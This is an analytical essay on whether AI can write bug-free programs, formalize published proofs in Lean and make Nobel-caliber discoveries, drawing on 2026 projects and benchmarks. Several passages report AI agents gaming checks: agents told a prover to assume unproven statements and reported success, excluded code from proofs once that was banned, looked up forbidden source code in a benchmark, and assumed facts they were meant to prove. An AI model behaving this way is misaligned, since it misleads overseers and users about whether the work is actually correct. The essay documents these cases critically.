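Suppose a programmer leaves one bug per 1,000 lines on average, and each line is equally likely to contain one, independently of the others. The chance that a 10,000-line program has no bugs is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

| Average rate of bugs | Expected bugs in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 lines | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 per 10,000 lines | 1 | 37% |
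| 1 per 95,000 lines | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 per 1,000,000 lines | 0.01 | 99% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of writing a clean 10,000-line program, a system can average no more than about one bug per 95,000 lines. If the judges wanted 20 clean programs in a row, the limit for the same chance would be about one bug per 1.9 million lines.

Bugs, like invented citations, tend to cluster, so more programs will be free of them than the table shows. This would help a system that was already close to the required rate, but one that left ten bugs in a typical program would still fall short.

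Nobody seems to have published a count of bugs per 1,000 lines that compares today's agents with human programmers. The available measurements are of other things, such as repairs and security holes.

One of them concerns V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Google has tested V8 heavily for years. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that search V8 for vulnerabilities: a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, and a system based on a language model. In six months the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and the language model found 45. Only about a quarter of the bugs overlapped, though further experiments put the overlap at roughly 60 per cent. When two searches find largely different bugs, there are probably others that neither has found. These results show how long bugs can remain in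 code that experts maintain, but they don't give a rate for Task 6, because V8 is much larger than 10,000 lines.

### Large programs that agents wrote in 2026

In January 2026, the coding company Cursor had agents work on a web browser. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week. Some agents planned the work and others carried it out, and at the peak about 2,000 were running at once. In February, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler for the programming language C (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*).

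ArtCraft followed in the autumn. It is a set of free apps that imitate commercial products such as Adobe's Creative Suite and Microsoft Office. A small team started it with coding agents, and hundreds of outside contributors then joined. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) summarizes Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch's study of the project.

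| Program | Lines | Cost | Human help | Results and known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Over 1 million | Trillions of tokens | An engineer designed the agent system and supplied web standards, but did not steer the agents while they ran | Could display Wikipedia and CNN, slowly; JavaScript switched off |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 100,000 | Just under $20,000 | A researcher set the main design goals and built the tests | Passed 99% of the tests in most suites; could not compile every project |
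| ArtCraft's seven launch apps | About 500,000 each, including tests | — | About 300 contributors per app | 30–40% of recorded changes and proposed changes fixed bugs |

The browser had bugs. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a repost of the programmer Simon Willison's first impressions, mentions a garbled tab name and a huge plus sign floating near Google's search button. Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works", and one of its engineers told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it. Cursor never meant to produce a finished browser, and Lin let the agents make small errors as they worked because requiring every change to be perfect would have slowed everything down.

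It would also have trouble with the library rule. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the agents had chosen almost all the libraries themselves. One of these, Taffy, handles part of web page layout, a central job of a browser. An agent also added an existing JavaScript engine because other agents had not finished theirs. Lin had never told the agents which parts to write themselves, so a clearer instruction might have prevented this.

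The compiler is better evidence for Brundage. The agents had no internet access and used only the standard library of Rust, the language they wrote in. Their compiler could build Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code, for three kinds of processor. It still depended on GCC, an established compiler, for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Chris Lattner, who created several well-known compiler tools, thought it resembled "a competent textbook implementation", as Willison (2026) reported in *The Claude C Compiler*.

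However, a non-expert could not have guided the project. Carlini chose some of the compiler's internal design and spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback for the agents. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux, he wrote a program that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to lie in the files compiled with the new compiler, and the agents could narrow it down. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke working code.

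Both projects also had unusually good specifications. Web standards describe how a browser should behave, and large test suites already exist for C. Willison called such tests "the cheat code". Few non-experts who want a new program can supply standards or tests like these.

ArtCraft's repairs are harder to interpret. A bug fix may correct a crash or a misplaced button, and a popular project attracts people who look for faults. It is also unclear from the study whether people or agents made the repairs. But about a third of the project's changes fix bugs, so it clearly has far more than one bug per 95,000 lines.

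Models have improved considerably since the winter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new models with helping the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, the models have also built an operating system from scratch. This is an impressive answer to the reader who named a kernel as an example of really difficult code, but an operating system can start and run programs and still have many bugs.

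### A test with programs of about the right size

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a systematic test of Task 6. For each of 200 existing programs, nine models had to write a new program that behaved the same way. They could run the original and read its documentation, but could not see its source code. The originals range from 212 lines to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635, just short of the bet's threshold.

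No model passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on six of the 200 programs. Models did better on simple command-line tools than on complex systems such as FFmpeg, which processes video. This supports the reader's objection that line counts don't capture difficulty.

These results understate what AI can do under the terms of the bet. Each attempt was limited to six hours, and Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program, while the bet's suggested budget is $1 million. The models also date from May or earlier. But the test was easier than Task 6 in one respect, because a model could run the original program to check what its own version should do, whereas a non-expert user might not know.

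The researchers also gave four models internet access but forbade them to look up the original code. Three of the four appeared to break the rules on 20 to 36 per cent of the programs, mostly by looking up that code. The bet's judges should therefore ask for programs that do not already exist, or keep the system offline.

### Why passing tests is not enough

A test runs a program on one input and checks the result. A program can pass all its tests and still have a bug that affects other inputs. Even a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take about 10²² years.

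Testers therefore pick a sample. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per program, and on average they run 79.7 per cent of the original program's lines, according to *SpecFirst* (2026). A model's program could pass all of them and still have bugs, either in features that the tests never reach or in lines that work in the tests but fail in other situations.

Suppose a program passes all 770 tests picked at random from the things its users do. At 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, or almost 4,000 failures in a million uses.

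Security is a particular problem because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, had Claude Fable 5 repair 200 vulnerabilities in real software. Its repairs passed the functional tests in 59.8 per cent of cases but the security tests in only 19 per cent, so an ordinary user could be happy with many of the programs that failed the security tests.

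Agents have also changed who does the checking. The software developer Ayende argues in *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* that writing code and verifying it used to be almost the same task, because whoever wrote a line also thought about whether it made sense. When an agent produces thousands of lines at once, someone has to check them separately, and the non-expert in Task 6 can't.

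### What a formal proof can add

Formal verification can show that a program is correct for every possible input. A programmer first writes a formal specification, which states precisely what the code should do. A computer then checks a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, much as the proof checker Lean checks proofs of theorems.

Verified software has been rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). The paper finds that ordinary coding agents can now write complete proofs without specialized software around them.

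*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote about 76,000 lines of security software, including encryption and a messaging program. They used SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for formal proofs. A checker called GNATprove turned the requirements into 49,280 small statements. One might be that the program never reads past the end of a list. GNATprove and related tools proved every statement, including 5,039 for a further 1,800 lines that a person had written.

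Philipp supervised the agents but wrote no code or proofs himself. Three parts of the collection took him about 16 hours in total and cost €150 in computing. One of them took six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be incomplete. If the specification for a program that sorts names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that every name in the input appear in the output, and someone still has to decide whether "de Vries" belongs under D or V.

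Philipp found real defects of this kind. In a program for secure connections, an agent had swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. GNATprove accepted the code because nobody had specified the order. The connection seemed to work until another program failed to decrypt the first encrypted message. Another piece of code, for an encryption method with several settings, was correct only for the smallest one. Tests with known answers exposed the mistake.

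If those two defects were the only ones to survive the proofs, the rate was about one per 38,000 lines, which would give a 10,000-line program a 77 per cent chance of having none. The real rate may have been worse, because there may have been other defects that nobody found. The calculated rate is still surprisingly close to the one per 95,000 lines in the table, and further tests caught both defects.

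Most of the collection is "verified" only in a limited sense. For the connection software and newest encryption methods, GNATprove ruled out certain kinds of error, such as reading past the end of a list, but did not show that the code computed the right result. Only a few simpler parts have that guarantee.

The agents also looked for ways around the checker. When one agent could not prove some statements, it told GNATprove to assume they were true and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. An expert could spot these tricks, but a non-expert would have seen only a report that everything had passed.

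Task 6 starts from plain language, so the weak point is translating what the user wants into a formal specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls this a "grand challenge" for reliable coding. An AI could reduce the risk by showing the user examples of what the program would do in unclear cases and asking whether they look right. But some requirements can't be formalized at all. Philipp's messaging program has a visual interface, and no proof can show that users will find it smooth or attractive.

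### What "reliably" adds

A single excellent program would not satisfy Task 6. Tests of smaller jobs suggest that success depends heavily on how familiar the work is. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 ordinary tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, and it succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts. At that rate, an agent would have only a 44 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

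The same model did much worse on unfamiliar code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from companies' private software, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8 per cent. This fits Marcus's view that AI does well on common cases and badly on unusual ones, although the score may also reflect company rules that any new employee would need time to learn. Both tests mainly measure how well an agent changes existing software, so neither directly shows how well it would write a new program.

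Some experienced programmers share Marcus's doubts. George Hotz now sides with Marcus after trying coding agents for six months. He concluded that they produce prototypes quickly but fail on the fine details, according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*. A strict judge of Task 6 would examine those details.

### Verdict on Task 6

On a strict reading, AI has not done Task 6 and is unlikely to do so by the end of 2027, though human programmers would fail by that standard too. Every large program above had known faults except the operating system, and no published evidence shows that it was free of them. Even the verified software needed an expert to check what the proofs had left out. A strict judge would also struggle to recognize success, because no amount of testing can show that a program built from a layperson's description has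 no bugs.

On a lenient reading, "bug-free" means a program does what its user wanted, with no more faults than careful professionals would leave. AI can probably already do this for ordinary software of 10,000 lines. Agents wrote a working compiler ten times as long for $20,000 in February, and the bet would allow 50 times that budget with much better models. The main doubt is whether agents could do it reliably for someone who can't read the code. In a fair test, non-experts would describe 20 new programs, agents and professional programmers would each write them from those descriptions, and users and independent testers would count the faults they found over the next few months.

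## Turning published proofs into computer-checked form

Task 10 requires an AI system to take a published mathematical proof, written for human readers, and rewrite it so that a computer can verify it. Mathematicians call this formalization, or autoformalization when AI does the writing. Task 10 is the only one of the ten tasks with a numerical pass mark, which is 20 papers out of 20.

### What a proof checker does

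Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, is also a programming language. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The user can postpone a step by typing "sorry" in its place, and Lean then marks the proof as incomplete.

Users can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Mathlib has more than two million lines of code and covers most undergraduate mathematics, much graduate mathematics and some research topics.

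The table shows a very short proof in words and in Lean.

| In words | In Lean |
|---|---|
| If m and n are even whole numbers, then m + n is even. | `theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by` |
| Since m is even, m = a + a for some whole number a. | `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` |
| Likewise, n = b + b for some whole number b. | `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` |
| So m + n is twice a + b, which makes it even. | `exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩` |

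The symbol ℤ stands for the whole numbers, and "hm" and "hn" name the assumptions that m and n are even. In the last line, a built-in routine called "omega" checks that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b).

A research paper would contain none of this, because any reader can see that the sum is even. Authors leave out much harder steps too, often replacing them with a phrase such as "by a similar argument", but Lean needs every step. Published proofs also rely on centuries of earlier work, and mathematicians have formalized only a tiny fraction of it, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* points out. A system therefore has to fill in what the author skipped and sometimes formalize results that the author cited.

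### How Litt and Davis changed the test

The original task was to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. Taken literally, this includes proofs thousands of pages long and proofs with mistakes, which nobody can formalize as they stand.

In a footnote to the word "arbitrary", Marcus and Brundage added the easier version that Daniel Litt worked out with Ernest Davis. It limits the test to papers that build on existing formal libraries, or that need at most N additional pages to connect them to one. The 20 papers must also come from different areas of mathematics.

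Litt is known for pushing back against AI hype. In March 2025 he bet, giving his opponent three-to-one odds, that AI would not be able to autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 by 2030, at a cost comparable to human experts'. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

The amendment leaves several questions open besides the value of N. If "existing libraries" means only Mathlib, few papers in some fields will qualify, but far more will if the judges also accept the large libraries that AI systems wrote in 2026. The judges must also decide whether a system has to convert every numbered statement in a paper or only the main theorem.

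They will also have to decide how closely the formal proof must follow the published one. A system that proved the same theorem in its own way would not have converted the published proof. But some departure is unavoidable, since the system has to invent whatever the author left out.

### Twenty out of twenty

If a system has the same chance p of converting each paper correctly, and its results on different papers are independent, its chance of passing is p²⁰.

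| Chance of success on each paper | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 96.6% | 50% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

Weakness in one field can lower a system's chance of passing. Suppose a system has a 99 per cent chance on each of 19 papers but only a 50 per cent chance on the last. Its average is still about 96.6 per cent, but its chance of succeeding on all 20 is 41 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it had that average chance on every paper.

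On the other hand, Brundage needs only one system to pass. If five systems each had a 90 per cent success rate and took the test separately, the chance that at least one of them passed would be about 48 per cent. The judges could remove this advantage by choosing a single system in advance.

The pass mark is much higher than in a Manifold question based on Marcus's original challenge, *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, which requires success on 75 per cent of the mathematical proofs posted in 2029 on arXiv, the main site for papers released before publication. Traders put the chance of that at 82 per cent. A system that barely met the 75 per cent standard would almost certainly fail the bet's test, although the bet's papers should be easier because they have to stay close to existing libraries.

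### From a year of help to a weekend of computing

In 2025, AI agents still needed a lot of human help with formalization. That September, members of Lean's online forum discussed Gauss, an agent that had just formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. Auguste Poiroux explained that people had refined the written plan when the agent struggled. Litt asked how much of the plan humans had written. Another mathematician, Adam Topaz, agreed that most of the plan's small steps would be implicit in an ordinary proof (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). So people had done part of what Task 10 requires of the AI.

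Mitchell Taylor and a colleague tried to formalize their own papers in February 2026. The job was "far from trivial" and the code was very poor, but they had two papers in Lean within a month. More than a dozen mathematicians in Taylor's field have since formalized their own papers.

By October, Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, thought the work had gone from possible to easy. His *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026) lists seven projects that he and his collaborators had finished in the previous two or three weeks. One formalized a 145-page paper he had written with a colleague. The agents took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of Lean, or nearly 1,900 lines per page. Another formalized a well-known theorem about the equations of fluid flow, which took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines.

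Armstrong runs these projects on $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT. He supplies the papers and describes the goal, and one agent manages up to 12 others. The agents map which results depend on which, write the most important statements in Lean, and "freeze" them so that no agent can later weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Whenever Lean rejects a proof, the agents can see the error and try again. Formalization is easier to automate than most of the bet's tasks because Lean checks each attempt within minutes and at almost no cost.

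The most famous result so far is Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pierre de Fermat conjectured around 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. Mathematicians had expected a formal version to take years. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote one between 7 and 17 August 2026. The formal proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib.

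Humans gave the agents only occasional mathematical guidance, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents failed at first because they lost track of the project, and they succeeded only after switching to software that organized the theorems for them. They followed other mathematicians' simplified account of Wiles's proof rather than his 1995 paper. By early September, the result had "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

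In October the company Axiom completed an even larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, called the longest proof in the history of mathematics. A week later Alonso listed another, a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a vast online reference work on algebraic geometry.

These projects are harder than Task 10 in one important way, because the agents had to formalize a great deal of background that no library contained. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and intermediate results missing from the library. The amendment makes the test considerably easier because Litt and Davis limited how much of this work a system has to do.

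### Papers that someone else chose

Armstrong and Anthropic chose their own projects, and nobody knows how many they would have abandoned if someone else had chosen. For Task 10, the judges should choose the papers, preferably after the developers have finished preparing the system.

A model that formalizes its own new proof has a further advantage, because it can choose an argument that is easy to express in Lean and its developers can publish a Lean version only when it works. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with a complete Lean proof. That figure isn't a success rate for Task 10, since the model was not converting papers that other people had written.

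Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case, because it has millions of lines of Lean but only a short outline in words, which experts could not make sense of. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the formalization was the only reason to take the result seriously. Task 10, by contrast, starts with an argument that people understand and converts it into one that a computer can check.

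Several groups have converted sets of other people's papers into computer-checked form. *Beyond the Library* (June 2026) described a system that formalized the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Only two of the seven formal proofs relied on Lean's axioms alone. In the other five, the system assumed well-known theorems from elsewhere without proving them.

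Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful success rate in *Paper2Lean*. Their agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, converted 20 papers totalling 411 pages. The agents completed every proof without placeholders, so all 20 passed by Lean's standard. Four specialists then compared the formal statements with the papers, with two examining each paper. They judged 473 of 494 items (95.7 per cent) faithful. Only 13 of the 20 papers were converted without any errors.

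At a success rate of 13 in 20, a system would have about one chance in 5,500 of passing the bet's test. That is probably too pessimistic, because three of the other seven papers had only one unfaithful item, and the judges might ignore a mistake in a side remark. But the papers were favourable to the system. They all came from one branch of mathematics, whereas Litt and Davis required different areas. The developers had also chosen the papers, and the agents could use a supporting library built largely from a textbook on that branch.

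Google DeepMind has worked on a far larger scale. Its *Formal Papers* collection appeared in early December 2026, and Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) reports that an outside group counted 27,939 papers in it on 5 December. The records list Gemini 4 among the models that did the work. The count omits any papers that the system tried and failed to convert, so it can't be used as a success rate.

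Many of these proofs also depend on what Google DeepMind calls "megatheorems", known results that the system took as axioms because no library contained a proof. The project lists them for each paper, so a judge could see which papers depend on them. A strict judge would accept a megatheorem only if someone had formalized its proof.

Some published proofs are wrong. The system in *Beyond the Library* found a gap in one of the STOC papers, and Google's records mark a key claim as disproved in 1,109 papers, or about 4 per cent, according to 新智元's Chinese-language article *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). Google warns that such a mismatch may come from an unstated assumption or from the AI's own translation. But if 4 per cent of papers did have a fatal error, a random set of 20 would have only a 44 per cent chance of containing no such paper. The judges should therefore replace any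 paper whose proof turns out to be faulty, because otherwise even a perfect system would usually fail.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the conclusion is the one in the paper, just as a program can meet its formal specification without doing what the user wanted. Formalization now fails mainly because the conclusion proved in Lean differs from the paper's.

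Bai and colleagues give an example from one of the 20 papers, which remarks that "by a similar argument" a quantity that changes over time settles down to a solution in a particularly strong sense, provided that a certain condition holds. The agents' version did not mention the changing quantity. It assumed the condition and then concluded that the condition held, so the whole proof was the single word "id", which returns whatever it is given.

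In the earlier example, the same mistake would produce the theorem "if the sum of two even numbers is always even, then the sum of two even numbers is always even." Lean accepts this because it is true. The agent responsible for comparing the formal statements with the paper had also accepted the faulty version.

A system can also add an assumption that the paper doesn't make. Bai and colleagues allowed this only after repeated failures, and only if an agent judged that something was missing, because authors often state an assumption once and then rely on it throughout a paper. In one case, though, the agents assumed key facts they were supposed to prove.

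People have several ways of catching such errors:

- If a trusted formal statement already exists, a program can compare the two. Anthropic did this for Fermat's Last Theorem, which was already stated in Mathlib. Most theorems in new papers have no such counterpart.
- Other agents can translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the paper, as in *Beyond the Library*. This is cheap, but an agent may miss the same point twice.
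- A mathematician can read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. The reader can skip the proof, however many thousands of lines it has.

The last method is the most reliable and takes less training than it might seem. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check the formal versions of his own papers later. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project for research on economics and computation, produces material meant to help authors check statements without learning Lean. The paper's author is often the best person to ask, because they know what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean. Google's system had not contacted its papers' authors. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* states that people must still verify that its statements are faithful.

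Errors can also come from Lean itself, though much more rarely. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) revealed a bug that let a bogus proof of the theorem, only a few lines long, appear as checked. Lean's developers have fixed it. The judges could guard against similar bugs by rechecking every proof with the latest version of Lean.

### Verdict on Task 10

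On a strict reading, nobody has yet demonstrated Task 10. A strict judge would choose 20 papers from different fields, allow no unproved assumptions and have specialists compare every formal statement with the original. No one seems to have published such a trial, and in the nearest equivalent, the system converted only 13 of 20 papers without an error. But that system used an older model than GPT-6 Astra, and developers have another year to improve how statements are checked, so AI could well meet this standard by the end of 2027.

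On a lenient reading, which counts only the main theorems, AI has very probably done the task. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, November 2026) gives a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that needs no background beyond Mathlib. These are nearly the same papers that Litt and Davis had in mind. The models are general-purpose coding agents, so they should satisfy the generality clause, even though Lean makes the whole system a hybrid.

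The bet's suggested budget is also generous, at $50,000 of computing and about 20 hours of human work for each of the 20 papers. Task 10 doesn't include the phrase "little or no human involvement", so a specialist could spend some of those hours pointing out unfaithful statements for the agents to correct. The main risk for Brundage is the pass mark, since a single subtle mismatch found only by the judges' experts would be enough to fail.

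## Making a Nobel-caliber discovery without human help

Task 9 requires AI to "come up with paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. The judges will have to decide whether a discovery is important and whether a person supplied the main idea, because no program can confirm either. Lean can confirm only that a proof is correct. The judges already have results to consider from the autumn of 2026, when AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

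### What the three conditions require

The Nobel committees are too slow to decide the bet. Peter Higgs helped predict a new particle in 1964 and shared the physics prize for it in 2013. The developers of AlphaFold won about four years after their main breakthrough, an unusually short wait, but even at that pace a prize for a discovery made today would come years after the deadline. The science prizes also go only to people. So the judges will have to compare AI's discoveries with the work of past winners.

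There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The field's best-known prizes are the $1 million awards that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for each of seven "Millennium" problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A theorem can be of Nobel caliber if physicists learn something about the world from it, since Roger Penrose shared the 2020 physics prize for work that centred on a mathematical proof about black holes. A strict judge might still not accept a theorem as a scientific discovery, especially since Marcus and Brundage mentioned mathematics in Task 10 but not in Task 9.

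By that standard, the best mathematical candidate might be the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Problem. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Williams (2026) says in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI solved it in September. But the equations are idealized, so the answer probably won't change how engineers predict the flow of real water.

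"Paradigm-shifting" is a separate condition. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who popularized the phrase, used "paradigm" for the assumptions and methods that researchers in a field share. Most research solves puzzles within a paradigm, and so does much Nobel-winning work. The 2017 physics prize went to people who detected gravitational waves, which Einstein had predicted a century earlier. Taken literally, Task 9 is harder than doing work that deserves a Nobel Prize.

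The third condition depends on how much people may help. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus expected AI built in 2026 or 2027 to be valuable to future laureates but doubted that it would soon "conceive of and execute" Nobel-caliber work on its own. "Conceive of" suggests that the AI must also choose the question. The bet's phrase, "come up with", is weaker, since someone can come up with the answer to another person's question. The feasibility clause also allows ten person-weeks of effort per task. A fair compromise would be to let people set up the system and name a problem, but not supply the ideas that solve it.

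### The problems AI solved in autumn 2026

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which can refute a conjecture without much theory, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

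The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. One condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true." The puzzle is to find out whether any set of values meets every condition. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of values.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the worst cases must take exponential time, meaning that each extra variable multiplies the time needed, on average, by at least some fixed factor greater than one. The new algorithm disproves their proposal, because its factor shrinks towards one as the puzzles grow.

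An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", according to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Even at $100 per million tokens, the model's 14 million tokens of output would cost only $1,400, not counting any attempts on problems it failed to solve. An OpenAI model independently reached a similar result.

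The discovery has no practical use so far. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every possibility only when a puzzle has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version also tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

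**VP ≠ VNP** is a result about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two look almost the same, but there are known shortcuts for computing the determinant of a large grid and none for the permanent. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) explains that no shortcut for the permanent can use only a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

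"Reasonable" here means a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size n, such as n² or n³. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed is at least an exponential of roughly (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's shows that it is at least an exponential of (log n)^(5/4). An exponent of 1 would give an ordinary power of n, so both bounds grow only slightly faster than a fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

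Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, according to the Chinese-language article *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The problem was posed in the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks P versus NP will still need new methods.

On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem in topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, and topologists had long wanted to know whether these existed in four dimensions. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) explains that each can be matched point by point with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously, but never smoothly. Grigori Perelman proved the original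 Poincaré conjecture, a different question, in the early 2000s.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It states where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the count of prime numbers follows a known formula. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers used several independent checkers to confirm that the proof was correct the day after Levent Alpöge released it.

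The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of these results but a weaker candidate for Task 9, because Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, helped find the central idea. According to his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had been trying to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and from there Claude "far outpaced" him. For a calculation about primes up to some number X, Claude proposed repeating a difficult construction √X times, which Alpöge expected to shock other mathematicians.

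Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Six weeks of one mathematician's time would fit within the bet's ten person-weeks. But he supplied mathematical direction, not just computers and a question. Quanta Magazine also wrote that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The Chinese-language article *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026) reports that some commenters gave Claude all the credit and said Alpöge had merely pulled the trigger. Their view is hard to reconcile with his own account, even though he is generous to Claude.

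On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. A team of AI agents produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The result is evidence that AI can be a very good collaborator, which is less than Task 9 requires.

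A judge can't use the names on a paper to determine how much humans contributed, because AI companies have different policies on authorship. OpenAI has named no human authors on its mathematical results since May, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still credits its researchers in the usual way. A judge also shouldn't count earlier published work as human involvement, since human laureates rely on earlier work too. The mathematician Tim Gowers noted that an OpenAI model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove a conjecture in geometry, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution.

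### Solving a famous problem or changing a field

A correct answer to an old question doesn't necessarily change how researchers think. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture implying that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on a certain class of problems. AI proved it in November 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof ruled out speedups most experts hadn't believed in and changes nothing about how to build quantum computers.

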